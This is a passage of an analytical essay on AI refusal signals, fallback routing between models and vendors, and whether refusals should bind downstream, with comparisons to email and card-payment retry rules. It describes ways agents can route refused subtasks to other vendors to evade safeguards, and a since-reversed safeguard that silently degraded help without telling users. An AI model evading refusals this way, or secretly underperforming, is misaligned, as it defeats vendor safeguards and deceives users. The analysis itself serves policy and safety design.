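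The `trigger` part was added later. In June, the sample published by Bricken and colleagues had only the two model names. That probably explains why UK AISI's documentation for Inspect describes the category as missing after a fallback.

If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway, the second model continues from the text already written, and the fallback block marks where it takes over. Only text carries over from the partial answer as context, and the developer still has to remove the first model's calls to their own tools before the next turn. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the second model starts again.

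### Which models may answer

Anthropic doesn't publish its recommendation for each model and category. A developer who wants to know in advance which model will answer, perhaps because the company has tested only one, can replace `"default"` with a list of up to three models. The API tries them in order, and if they all decline it returns the last refusal. Each one must be a permitted target for the model that refused. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Fallback credit* gave these:

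| Model that refused | Permitted targets |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

A program that sends the same beta header can read the list from the `allowed_fallback_models` field in Anthropic's directory of models. Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry don't expose the field, so developers there have to copy the list into their code and keep it current. In June the only permitted switch was from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and a list copied then would now be incomplete. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback, but its users can configure a retry in Anthropic's client library or write their own.

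Developers who name specific models appear to bypass the routing by category. Anthropic's recommendations by category are part of the default mode, and its rules for named lists don't mention categories. A developer who lists Opus 4.8 would therefore presumably get an attempt on that model even in a category where Anthropic recommends none. The permitted list applies either way.

Sometimes the second model is itself overloaded or over its rate limit. The API then skips the attempt and returns the original refusal with one more field:

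```json
"stop_details": {
  "type": "refusal",
  "category": "cyber",
  "recommended_model": "claude-opus-4-8"
}
```

The program can send the request directly to the model named in `recommended_model`, although Anthropic describes the name as a hint and doesn't guarantee an answer. A null value means only that the API didn't skip an attempt. The second model may have run and declined too, or Anthropic may have had no model to recommend.

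### Why reasoning extraction has no recommended model

Anthropic recommends no fallback model for `"reasoning_extraction"`. It doesn't explain why, but the category differs from the others in two ways that probably matter.

The cause is usually a standing instruction, such as a "trace" field in a tool's input, which would go to the second model with the rest of the request. The restriction also protects Anthropic's models from being copied. A slightly older Claude model is less useful for attacking a computer system, but its reasoning may still be worth copying, so moving the request to that model wouldn't remove the concern.

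The prompt is also easy to fix. A developer who wants to see how the model reached its answer can set the `display` option to "summarized" and read the summary in the response's separate thinking blocks. The login-form subagent would lose little besides its "trace" field. Of all Anthropic's categories, this one makes it clearest what a program should do.

### Later turns and subagents

The flagged text stays in the conversation, so Fable 5 would probably refuse the next turn as well. To avoid another refusal, the API records which model answered and sends later requests that include `fallbacks` straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The API stores the model's name and a hash of the conversation (a fixed-length code computed from the text), but not the messages.

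Sticky routing also applies to harmless questions. If the developer next asks the same agent to suggest a clearer variable name, Opus 4.8 will answer that too. The response has no fallback block, because no model declined that turn. To detect this, the program has to check `usage.iterations`, a list of the attempts behind each response, for a `fallback_message` entry with no entry for Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the routing will last the hour, so the conversation can return to Fable 5 even if the developer changes no settings.

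The `fallbacks` parameter covers one request. If a tool calls a subagent, the subagent's model calls need the parameter too. A developer could turn on fallback for the orchestrator, see it work, and still get a refusal with no fallback from a subagent that tests a password form. Bricken and colleagues point out that a refusal switches only the agent that received it to the fallback model, while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. A finished job can therefore contain work by two models, even though a log of requested models would show only one.

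To find unfinished work, Anthropic suggests recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, then watching the gap between the two counts. Sticky routing can hide this gap because it sends later turns straight to a fallback model. For example, if an agent system gets ten refusals and fallback models answer seven of them, three subtasks are unfinished. If fallback models then answer five sticky turns, the counts are ten refusals and twelve fallback answers, so the gap no longer shows the unfinished subtasks. Counting sticky turns separately avoids this error.

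### The fallback credit

Fallback can be expensive in long conversations. Each turn includes all the earlier turns, so providers keep a processed copy, called a prompt cache, and charge less for reading it than for processing the text again. The cache works for only one model, so a second model has to write its own. In June 2026, writing a five-minute cache cost 1.25 times the normal input price, writing a one-hour cache cost twice the normal price, and reading a cache cost a tenth of it.

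An agent with 100,000 cached tokens would pay for the equivalent of 125,000 tokens when it moved to the second model, compared with 10,000 if that model had already cached the conversation. Anthropic refunds the difference as a "fallback credit". Server-side fallback and Anthropic's client library apply it automatically. A program that builds its own retry has to opt in with a header, read `fallback_credit_token` from the refusal and include it in the new request.

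Anthropic set these conditions in October 2026:

- The retry must arrive within five minutes of the refusal.
- It must come from the same organisation and workspace, or from the same caller identity on Bedrock and Google Cloud.
- The new model must be a permitted target.
- The system prompt, messages, tools and other fields that shape the prompt must match the refused request exactly. The model, length cap and temperature may change.

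If the first model refuses partway through an answer, the program can also append the partial answer to the conversation and have the second model continue it. In that case a second field, `fallback_has_prefill_claim`, is true.

The matching rule discourages programs from removing a passage they suspect of triggering the filter. A program that does so loses the credit, which it would keep by resending the same text to another model. In a long conversation, leaving the prompt unchanged is cheaper.

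It is less clear whether a program can use a token twice. In June 2026, AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* called it a one-time token and listed prior redemption as a cause of failure. Anthropic's October page states that the server stores nothing about the token, which would make a second use hard to detect. The two platforms may work differently.

A retry doesn't need the token. If the API rejects the token, the program can resend the request without it at the normal price. AWS calls the credit "a cost optimization, not a functional requirement". However, if Anthropic's servers had already run tools such as a web search during the refused request, a retry without the token runs them again and the customer pays for them twice. Anthropic advises developers to report that cost to the caller before retrying.

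### What a cyber and a bio fallback cost

In Anthropic's fallback example, Fable 5 reads 535 input tokens and declines, then Opus 4.8 reads 412 input tokens and writes 264 output tokens. The numbers are probably illustrative, since the answer shown is a one-line greeting. The example has no cached text, so no credit applies.

The category determines whether the customer pays for the first attempt. As of November 2026, Anthropic doesn't charge for a cyber refusal that arrives before any output, but it does charge for a bio refusal, to deter large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The billed tokens are:

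| Refusal category | Fable 5 input | Opus 4.8 input | Opus 4.8 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"cyber"` | 0 | 412 | 264 |
| `"bio"` | 535 | 412 | 264 |

To get a cost, multiply each number by the list price for that model and type of token. As an illustration, assume that an input token costs twice as much on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, and that an output token on Opus 4.8 costs five times as much as an input token. Measured in Opus 4.8 input tokens, the totals are

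- cyber: 412 + 5 × 264 = 1,732
- bio: 1,732 + 2 × 535 = 2,802

With those ratios, the bio request costs 62% more for the same answer. If input cost the same on both models, the request would cost 31% more. In every category, a refusal that arrives after Fable 5 has started writing is billed for the input and the output already produced.

The response's main token counts are the same in both cases because they cover only the model that answered. The 535 tokens appear in `usage.iterations` whether or not Anthropic charged for them. A program that estimates its costs has to read that list and then check the category in the fallback block.

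### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI's first version of fallback didn't need the developer's consent. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. According to OpenAI's page on these safeguards, affected accounts could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining its Trusted Access programme. Developers could see which model had responded in their API request logs, but at first only an early test version of Codex's command-line tool displayed a notice of the switch.

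Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, soon had a signal that software could read. A code change titled *Feat: add model reroute notification* defined a message that would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "method": "model/rerouted",
  "params": {
    "threadId": "...",
    "turnId": "...",
    "fromModel": "gpt-5.3-codex",
    "toModel": "gpt-5.2",
    "reason": "highRiskCyberActivity"
  }
}
```

A copy of the code under *codex-protocol* dates the change to 17 February, twelve days after the launch. The message has much the same content as Anthropic's fallback block. Its developers intended it to be general enough to cover other model switches later, such as those made for capacity reasons, so a program should check `reason` before it counts a reroute as a refusal.

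With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let users choose whether to retry a prompt on a less capable model. According to its GPT-5.6 safety report, the safeguards on Sol, one of the models in that family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Because this also obstructs legitimate work, OpenAI added the retry option to ChatGPT and Codex. In June 2026, OpenAI explained that "retry with a faster model" resent the request to GPT-5.6 Luna, which didn't use the extra checks. It also said that Codex would not use the option to switch models silently.

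It is unclear whether that option still exists. OpenAI's July edition of the same help page no longer mentions it, but that edition is much shorter, so the option may have been removed only from the page and not from the product. OpenAI still reroutes some requests. In November, its troubleshooting guide for Daybreak still listed a message that a request had gone to a fallback model among the things that even approved customers might see.

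According to OpenAI's November page on cybersecurity checks, the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. The page describes errors and lost access but no rerouting, so a developer using the API can expect a `cyber_policy` error and no substitute answer. OpenAI's pages on these checks describe no equivalent of Anthropic's `fallbacks` parameter, so developers would have to write their own code to retry on another model.

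### Whether a weaker model can safely answer

Both companies base their safeguards on what a model can do, and Anthropic sets them separately for each model and policy category. If Fable 5 could turn a vague question into a working attack and Opus 4.8 could not, the question may be safe for Opus 4.8 to answer.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, while Sol refused 59%.

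Based on these numbers, a trick that fails on Astra has a fair chance of working on Sol, which is acceptable only if Sol's answer is much less dangerous. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to approved customers. In November 2026, customers with the first level of Daybreak access got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but had the standard safeguards on Astra. OpenAI suggested that these customers use GPT-6 Sol or Luna if they want fewer refusals.

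For a single question, the argument is persuasive. Anyone with an Anthropic account can ask Opus 4.8 directly, so a fallback to it gives them no answer they couldn't already get. If Opus 4.8 answers a question it shouldn't, the fault is in its own safeguards.

Fallback also makes broad filters less disruptive. Bricken and colleagues explained in June that Anthropic had tuned Fable 5's classifiers first to be hard to defeat, so some harmless technical work would trigger them. Anthropic released the model with fallback on every biology and cybersecurity topic to offer it sooner for everything else. The developer with the login form still gets a test from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, though it might be slightly worse.

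The argument is weaker for long agent tasks. By the time a classifier stops it, Fable 5 may have mapped the system, found the weak point and written most of the code. Opus 4.8 then receives that history and has to supply only the last step. Opus 4.8 would not have produced the same material if asked from the beginning. In a streamed response, Opus 4.8 can continue a sentence that Fable 5, the stronger model, began.

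Anthropic doesn't describe any adjustment for this. Its November list of models with classifiers that return these refusals includes Opus 5 but not Opus 4.8, so a request that falls back to Opus 4.8 may depend more on the model's own judgement. A request that falls back to Opus 5 still goes through a classifier, and if Opus 5 declines it, the request can go on to Opus 4.8 if the developer has listed both.

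### Sending the request to another vendor

A developer can write a fallback to any company's model in two lines:

```python
if response.stop_reason == "refusal":
    response = call_other_vendor(messages)
```

Anthropic's API enforces its list of permitted targets when a request uses `fallbacks` or redeems a credit. A program that instead sends a new request to a different company avoids that check. The other company has no reason to consult Anthropic's list and doesn't know that another vendor has just declined the same text. If the program uses a gateway that presents all vendors in one format, it may only need to change the model name.

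The capability argument doesn't apply to a retry on another vendor's model. Anthropic knew roughly what Opus 4.8 can do and how it is protected when it chose that model as a target. The other vendor's model might be as capable as Fable 5 in the refused area and have looser safeguards, or it might be stricter, and the two lines of code would be the same in either case.

Automatically retrying a refused request on another model adds little for one person with one question, since a determined person could always ask elsewhere. It matters more for agents, because an orchestrator can use the strongest model for every step it will perform and send only the refused steps to other models. If the strongest model refuses 5 of 100 subtasks, it still does the other 95, and nobody has to notice the refusals. This is as useful to somebody attacking a system as it is to a developer whose harmless tests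 keep getting blocked.

There is little evidence of how often this happens. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a researcher whose work Codex kept blocking wrote that Trusted Access seemed to be available only in the United States, and asked whether researchers would have to move to other AI tools. This is one person considering switching by hand, but it shows why legitimate users might want an automatic switch, and each false positive gives developers another reason to write one.

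If the next model is on the refusing vendor's permitted list, a careful orchestrator could proceed and report the switch. For any other model, it could first ask the developer, who knows whose login form it is. Anthropic's API already provides the information needed for this check, but whoever writes the orchestrator decides whether to use it.

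## What would make a refusal binding downstream

An orchestrator that receives the stop reason "refusal" is free to stop, ask the developer, or send the work to another company. A refusal becomes binding only if a rule covers the receiving program and someone can notice and respond when the program breaks it.

### Where an obligation could come from

The most familiar way to make a refusal binding is by contract. Vendors' terms already restrict what customers may do with a model, and Anthropic's `"frontier_llm"` category enforces one of those restrictions. A vendor could add a term that forbids customers from sending a refused request to another company. The term would bind the customer but not the second company, which never signed it. The vendor would also rarely learn of a breach, because it doesn't see what its customers send elsewhere.

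Account enforcement doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation. OpenAI can withdraw access from a customer who keeps sending flagged requests, but it counts only the requests it receives. Retrying a refused request with another vendor adds nothing to the customer's record at OpenAI, so a strict account policy could encourage developers to retry elsewhere.

A protocol can also set rules. The Agent Client Protocol already has a modest one, under which the agent leaves a refused prompt out of the next prompt. Developers mostly follow protocol rules because software that breaks them stops working with other software. For example, a malformed message produces an error at once. But an agent that asks a second vendor to do the refused work still sends valid messages, so it goes unnoticed because there is no error.

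If the orchestrator is a model, the developer can instead add a sentence to its system prompt telling it to bring every refusal to a person. This covers all vendors and takes almost no effort. But it works only if the model still follows the instruction late in a long job and the refusal is still recognizable after a gateway and a subagent have converted it.

A technical lock removes that dependence by putting the rule in code that the agent can't change. OpenAI recommended something close to this in November 2026 for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. Developers should check each proposed tool call against the approved scope, set network boundaries that don't depend on the agent, and "fail closed", which means blocking the action whenever the check is unavailable. A company could apply the same idea to refusals in the gateway through which all its model calls pass:

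```python
def send(subtask_id, request, vendor):
    if subtask_id in refused:
        raise NeedsReview(subtask_id)
    response = vendor.call(request)
    if response.stop_reason == "refusal":
        refused.add(subtask_id)
    return response
```

After one vendor declines the login-form test, this gateway doesn't send that subtask to any vendor until a person clears it. The lock applies to the subtask, so rewording the request doesn't lift it. An orchestrator that can create subtasks could still open a new one for the same work. Locking the whole job would prevent that, but it would also stop the library updates and the work on missing tests, which no vendor objected to.

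Enforcing a refusal at the gateway also requires network controls, because an agent with its own key for another vendor and an open connection can bypass the gateway. A company can block that route for its own agents, but a vendor can't block it for its customers.

### Email's rule against repeating a rejected message

Email has a rule about repeated requests that works across millions of independently run servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the standard that mail servers use to exchange messages. The IETF's *Protocol Action* notice records the approval of the latest revision, *SMTP* (2025), as an Internet Standard.

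The receiving mail server answers each command with a three-digit code and usually some text. With a few listed exceptions, the sending program must act on the code and leave the text for people. A code that begins with 4 means a temporary failure, such as 450 for a busy mailbox. The sender should wait, generally at least 30 minutes, and keep trying for at least four or five days. A code that begins with 5 means a permanent failure, such as 550 for a mailbox that doesn't exist or a message that breaks the server's policy. The sender should not repeat the exact request.

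Under the IETF's guidance, an SMTP server should reject a command with a code beginning with 4 if the identical command could succeed later without any change on either side, and with a code beginning with 5 if it could not. A program that doesn't recognize 559 can still treat it as permanent because of its first digit. AI refusal signals have no such digit, so a program that meets an unfamiliar stop reason or category can't tell from the value whether retrying makes sense.

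The rule against resending is narrow. If a server has received a whole message and rejected it permanently, the sender should not try the same server again until the user has reviewed the message and the response. The user may correct the address and send it again. The *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Enhanced Status Codes Registry*, kept by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), describes a permanent failure as one that requires a change to the message or the destination. A sender therefore breaks no rule by sending a rejected message to a different recipient.

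The IETF can't fine anyone, and its "should not" is weaker than its "must not" because it allows exceptions. Email senders comply mainly because resending a rejected message is pointless. Only the servers for the recipient's domain can deliver to that recipient, so the sender can't turn to a competitor. The receiving server also records the name and network address of the machine that connected to it, so its operator can identify and block a persistent sender.

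Even this rule weakened when servers misused the codes. According to *Semantics of 554 greeting?*, a thread on an IETF mailing list, some Microsoft servers used to greet senders with a permanent code when they were only overloaded. By default, the mail program Postfix therefore tries the domain's next server after a permanent refusal at the greeting. Orchestrator developers have the same reason to write exceptions if vendors return firm refusals for requests that turn out to be harmless.

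### A fee for retrying a declined card

Card payments come closer to the AI case because a merchant has a financial reason to retry a declined payment. The merchant's bank, called the acquirer, sends each payment request through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The issuer approves it or returns a decline code.

A written limit on repeats had not worked. Visa's rules allowed four further attempts in 16 days, but merchants went far beyond that, according to Visa's *New Rules and Fees to Enhance Ecosystem Risk Performance* (2019), a notice to banks in Latin America and the Caribbean. Part of the cause was the signal. Many issuers used one code for every decline, so a merchant couldn't distinguish a stolen card from an empty account. Visa sorted the codes into four categories and attached fees:

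| Category | Example | When a fee applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Issuer will never approve | Stolen card | From the first repeat |
| 2. Issuer cannot approve at this time | Insufficient funds | From the 16th repeat in 30 days |
| 3. Issuer cannot approve with these details | Expired card | As in category 2, and above 10,000 declines a month for one merchant |
| 4. Generic codes | Codes that fit nowhere else | As in category 2, and to the issuer if they exceed 5% of its declines |

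Each fee was US$0.10 for a domestic payment and US$0.25 for a cross-border one, so a merchant that retried 1,000 stolen cards once each would cost its acquirer $100 or $250. The acquirer can pass the charge on to the merchant. *Excessive Transaction Attempts, PCN Compliance Integrity Fees and Advice Decline Fees*, a merchant guide from the Canadian bank TD, lists such charges from Visa and Mastercard. One Mastercard fee for repeated attempts rose from $0.05 to $0.78 in February 2026. TD gives no reason, but the size of the rise suggests that five cents hadn't deterred enough merchants.

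Visa also bound the other parties. An issuer that approves a payment after declining it as "never" faces enforcement, which discourages issuers from using the category carelessly. Processors must not alter the issuer's code. A similar rule would have kept the vaccine team's "bio" category from being changed to "content_filter". Acquirers may not change details such as the merchant's country or type of business between attempts, as some had been doing to find gaps in issuers' fraud detection.

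Some systems exploited a similar gap in Mastercard's rules, avoiding penalties by retrying with a slightly different amount, according to TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards*. Mastercard now bars any further attempt with the same card at the same merchant for 30 days after certain decline codes, whatever the amount. This rule is possible because the card number stays the same when other details change. A request to a language model has no such fixed identifier. Anyone can reword it, and a program that compares exact text would treat the reworded version as new.

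The card network can enforce its rules because it carries both attempts, recognizes the card and the merchant, and has a bank to charge. But the shopper can still pay another way. Visa's *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission* (2020) acknowledges that a never-retry code can make the issuer lose the sale or send the buyer to a competitor's payment method. So neither email nor card payments provide a precedent for a refusal that stops someone from going to a competitor.

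### Which conditions hold between AI vendors

Most of what makes the email and card rules work exists within one AI vendor's service and is missing between two:

| Condition | Email | Card networks | Within one AI vendor | Between two AI vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees both attempts | The receiving server | The network | The vendor | A gateway or cloud platform, if both requests pass through it |
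| What identifies the refused thing | The message and its recipient | The card number | The conversation | Text that the sender can reword |
| What identifies the sender | The connecting machine | The merchant and its bank | The account, and the end user if the developer labels them | Separate accounts |
| What a repeat costs | A wasted attempt, perhaps a block | A fee | A charge for some refusals, perhaps lost access | The normal price of a request |

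OpenAI's `safety_identifier` is a way to recognize a person across requests, but it may not do so reliably even within OpenAI. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it, and a person blocked in one application could use another under a different identifier.

Two vendors could in principle match users if developers gave both the same hash of an email address. This would create a shared list of people flagged by a classifier. If entries were as hard to remove as OpenAI's identifier blocks, someone flagged by mistake at one company could also be blocked at another, with no obvious place to appeal. Card networks avoid much of this problem because a declined card number reveals little about its owner, who can usually get a new one.

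A cloud platform is the nearest thing to a shared network. Amazon's Bedrock already passes Anthropic's refusals on to Amazon's customers. In June 2026, AWS gave a sample refusal in which the customer can see that Anthropic's usage policy blocked the request. The arrangement covers retries only among Claude models, because the retry credit requires a permitted target. But Bedrock also sells other companies' models, so Amazon could notice when a request that Claude declined goes to one of them a minute later.

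Amazon would need a reason to act on a refusal signal. It also earns money from the retry, and a customer who objected could move the retry to another cloud. Visa has more leverage because merchants can't easily stop accepting its cards.

A fee needs less cooperation. As of November 2026, Anthropic already charges for some refusals that arrive before any output. Unlike a card network's fee, the charge is the same for a first refusal as for a tenth, and it doesn't apply to a retry with another vendor. If every vendor charged for refusals, though, a program that tried four of them to get an answer would pay for each refusal. The total would be trivial for a short question, but for an agent that sends a long conversation with every request, it might be enough to make a developer investigate.

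### What binding would prevent, and what it would cost

The model that refuses may have information the next model lacks, from the rest of the conversation or from earlier traffic on the account. Suppose an agent spends an hour mapping the systems of a company its user doesn't work for, and the first vendor's model then refuses to write the exploit. The orchestrator can send the second vendor's model only that last step, phrased as a small programming exercise. The second model might refuse if it had the full history, but the orchestrator controls what it receives.

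Repeated attempts also raise the chance that something harmful gets through. If a model refuses a harmful request with probability *p*, and a program tries *n* models that err independently, the chance that at least one answers is

1 − *pⁿ*

If each model refuses a harmful request with probability *p* = 0.9, a program that tries one model gets answers to 10% of harmful requests, and one that tries three gets answers to 27%. Trying more models also helps harmless requests get through. If each model wrongly refuses 1% of them, a program that stops at the first refusal loses 1% of its legitimate requests, while one that tries all three loses almost none.

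These two effects can be compared. Take 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful:

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The first refusal is final | 10 | 999 |
| The program tries two more models | 27 | Fewer than 1 |

In this invented example, a binding rule prevents 17 harmful answers and blocks 999 legitimate tasks, or nearly 60 for each harmful answer prevented. Both numbers would be smaller with real models, which don't err independently because the same alarming words tend to cause errors in all of them. The ratio still depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are, and whether it is acceptable depends on what the harmful answers contain. Blocking sixty legitimate tasks might be justified to prevent help with a pathogen, but not to prevent an insult.

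False positives are hard to avoid in security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from somebody patching software or somebody planning to attack it. OpenAI concluded that restrictions had made good-faith work harder and began to check people's identity instead. A binding refusal would partly undo this change, because a penetration tester approved by OpenAI could lose access to the approved model if another company's classifier, which had no record of the approval, had already flagged the same request.

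The example also shows a problem of authority. The tester chose OpenAI, accepted its terms and passed its checks. If a rival's refusal were also binding at OpenAI, the tester would be subject to a policy they never agreed to, and the strictest vendor in any chain would set the rules for the other vendors' customers. Commercial restrictions make this worse. A binding `"frontier_llm"` refusal would let Anthropic stop a customer from getting help with a competing model from Anthropic's competitors.

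Binding refusals would also create a new way to disrupt a system, because text planted in a web page or document could set off one vendor's filter and halt the whole pipeline.

Finally, the people a binding rule most needs to stop have other options. In the same February announcement, OpenAI said it expected many cyber-capable models from different providers, including open-weight models, to become widely available soon. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, with no vendor involved to honour another company's refusal. A rule between vendors would therefore mostly restrain customers who weren't trying to evade it, though it would still stop careless automatic retries, which may be the more common problem.

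### Force by ground of refusal

These arguments don't apply equally to every refusal, so a refusal's force could depend on its ground. Severe harm justifies more lost work than a breach of house rules, and a commercial restriction justifies none at another company. A scheme along those lines might look like this:

| Ground | Example | Retry with the same vendor | Retry with another vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
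| Law | Child sexual abuse material | No | No, where the same law applies |
| Severe harm | Dangerous laboratory methods | Only on a permitted target | Only after a person reviews it |
| Vendor policy | Google's harassment threshold | If the customer can change the setting | Yes |
| Commercial restriction | Help with a competing model | No | Yes |
| Model capability | A security question that Fable 5 is too capable to answer safely | On a permitted target | Only if the other model is no more dangerous, which is hard to establish |

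Visa's experience suggests that a refusal on legal grounds is harder to make binding than it looks. Its code 93 marks a transaction that can't be completed because of a "violation of law". Visa placed the code in its never-approve category in 2019 and moved it out in April 2021, along with other codes that might describe temporary conditions. Merchants could then retry up to 15 times in 30 days. A purchase that is illegal in one country may be legal in another, and the same is true of some requests to a model. The second vendor also has to obey the law whether or not the first one refused. A legal refusal is therefore more a warning than a new duty, except for content that is illegal nearly everywhere.

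Visa has kept adjusting the categories. In 2019 it also listed code 57, for transactions not permitted to the cardholder, as never-approve. In October 2025 it folded that code into the general "do not honor" response, and from 25 October 2026 it treats the code as never-approve again, according to *Changes to Visa response codes (2026)*, a notice from the payment company Checkout.com. Visa can do this because it alone writes the rules for the whole network. AI vendors would need a body to decide which grounds for refusal are binding and to correct the list when it proved wrong.

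Today's signals also don't give the reason for a refusal clearly enough. Anthropic's `"cyber"` category, for example, identifies a subject but not the severity of the harm. A classifier's accuracy doesn't show how severe the harm is either. As of September 2026, the categories where Anthropic measured few false positives were `"bio"`, `"frontier_llm"` and `"reasoning_extraction"`, and the last two protect Anthropic's business. A rule that gave the most force to the most reliable classifiers would bind other vendors to all three, including the two they have the least reason to follow.

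A vendor would also be tempted to label too many refusals as severe, since doing so would have no downside for it. Visa addressed this problem by holding issuers to their claim that they would "never" approve a payment. An AI vendor could similarly agree to call a refusal final only if none of its other models would answer the request. Most of Anthropic's refusals of security questions would fail this test, because Anthropic offers a weaker model that may answer them. Those refusals restrict only which model should do the work. `"reasoning_extraction"`, which has no recommended fallback, would pass even though its purpose is commercial, so the test can rule out a claim of severe harm but can't establish one.

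An orchestrator can already act on the test. If Fable 5 declines the login-form test and Opus 4.8 writes it, the first refusal was probably about Fable 5's capability, and the orchestrator has no reason to treat the subject as closed. If every permitted target also declines, the objection is more likely to be to the request itself, and the developer should see the request before another company does.

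## How much a refusal should disclose

A developer reviewing a declined request needs to know why the provider declined it to decide whether to reword it, appeal or send it elsewhere. But a provider returns the same explanation to everyone who triggers the filter, including people trying to get past it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes persistent threat actors who test the company's safeguards continuously. A reason that helps an honest developer fix a prompt also shows these actors which rule stopped them.

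### What a reason tells each reader

A broad reason helps honest developers more than it helps attackers, who usually know what they asked for. Somebody who asks for malware learns almost nothing from the category `"cyber"`. But suppose the "trace" field in one of the login-form subagent's tools caused its refusal. Without a category, the developer would probably assume the request for an exploit was the cause and spend an hour rewording it, when the category `"reasoning_extraction"` would have let them fix the tool in a few minutes.

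Information theory gives a way to measure this. If a reader expected an outcome with probability *p*, seeing it gives them

−log₂ *p* bits

of information. Say the malware writer was 99% sure that the filter would cite cyber harm. The category then gives them −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.01 bits. If the developer thought there was a 5% chance that the reasoning field was to blame, the category gives them −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits. The probabilities are invented, but the difference should hold for most broad categories.

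More precise reasons would help people trying to get around a filter as well as honest agents. If a refusal identified the sentence that triggered it or gave a score, a person testing the filter could see after each attempt whether they were getting closer to an answer. The same detail would save an honest agent from clearing its whole history. The documented refusal fields at Anthropic and OpenAI include neither the sentence nor a score. Google and Microsoft can return scores for their adjustable filters, where the risk is smaller because the customer can often change the threshold.

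A provider could also disclose the source of the text that triggered a refusal without identifying the text itself. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. If a refusal gave "web search result" as the source, an honest developer would know to drop a page. A person testing their own prompt would learn little from the source, since they already know they wrote the text.

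### What vendors disclose

Anthropic gave no explanation for refusals in 2025, but now returns a category and a sentence meant only for display. The sentence adds little for honest developers or attackers, and when the category is null, both learn only that a classifier triggered the refusal.

OpenAI's safety alerts about agents are similarly coarse, since the `reason` only restates one of four error types. Customers with zero data retention get a null `reason` but lose little, because OpenAI documents the error type as always present. OpenAI uses the phrase "customer-safe" to define `reason`, which suggests that it considers some fuller descriptions unsafe to share.

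OpenAI seems to have reduced what it discloses in one case. It explained in June 2026 that some models and app versions still used an older notice, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which identified the subject and showed that the problem was a pattern of requests. The newer notice for a blocked answer, "This content can't be shown", does neither. A high volume of risky requests can lead OpenAI to run extra checks on everything an account sends, including requests about other subjects, so a user who sees only the newer notice might keep rewording a harmless question when the cause is their earlier requests.

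When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) described a safeguard that made Claude less effective at helping develop frontier language models, without notifying the user. After the researcher Nathan Lambert and others objected, Anthropic reversed the decision late the next day, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported. From that week, flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, and the API returned a reason.

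The best argument for secrecy comes from Anthropic. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company wrote that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. If this is right, disclosure leads to broader filters that affect more honest users. Fable 5's visible safeguards were broad enough to move Understanding AI's reporter to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?", although the same question got a normal answer the next day.

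Nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim about false positives, which weakens the argument. Users who received a worse answer didn't know that a safeguard had acted, so they had no reason to complain. Anthropic relies on such complaints to narrow its filters, and asks users to report mistaken blocks. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the border between frontier model development and other AI research, including safety research, is blurry. A safety researcher whose work was misclassified might have concluded that their own method didn't work.

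Anthropic called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Disclosure lets people argue about whether a restriction is justified, but it doesn't settle the question.

### Charging for refusals

A provider can keep giving reasons for refusals but make them more expensive to collect. In June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for a Fable 5 refusal that arrived before any output or count it against the customer's rate limits, so a person could test the classifier as often as they liked without using up money or quota.

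On 25 August, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* still described these refusals as unbilled. Since September, Anthropic has charged for those in the categories `"bio"`, `"frontier_llm"` and `"reasoning_extraction"` at the same rates as other requests. Refusals in every category now count against rate limits. Anthropic justifies the charges by citing circumvention at scale and few false positives in the billed categories, and it may change the list as it keeps measuring.

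Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes large-scale distillation, in which companies train their own models on Claude's answers. These companies buy access from resellers who spread the traffic over networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's API and other cloud platforms. Rate limits do little against this because each new account has its own limit. Per-token charges add up no matter how many accounts share the work, and Anthropic applies them on every platform.

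The charge is probably a weak deterrent for anyone working on a smaller scale. At an assumed price of $10 per million input tokens:

| Refused request | Input tokens | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| One short test | 500 | $0.005 |
| 10,000 short tests | 5,000,000 | $50 |
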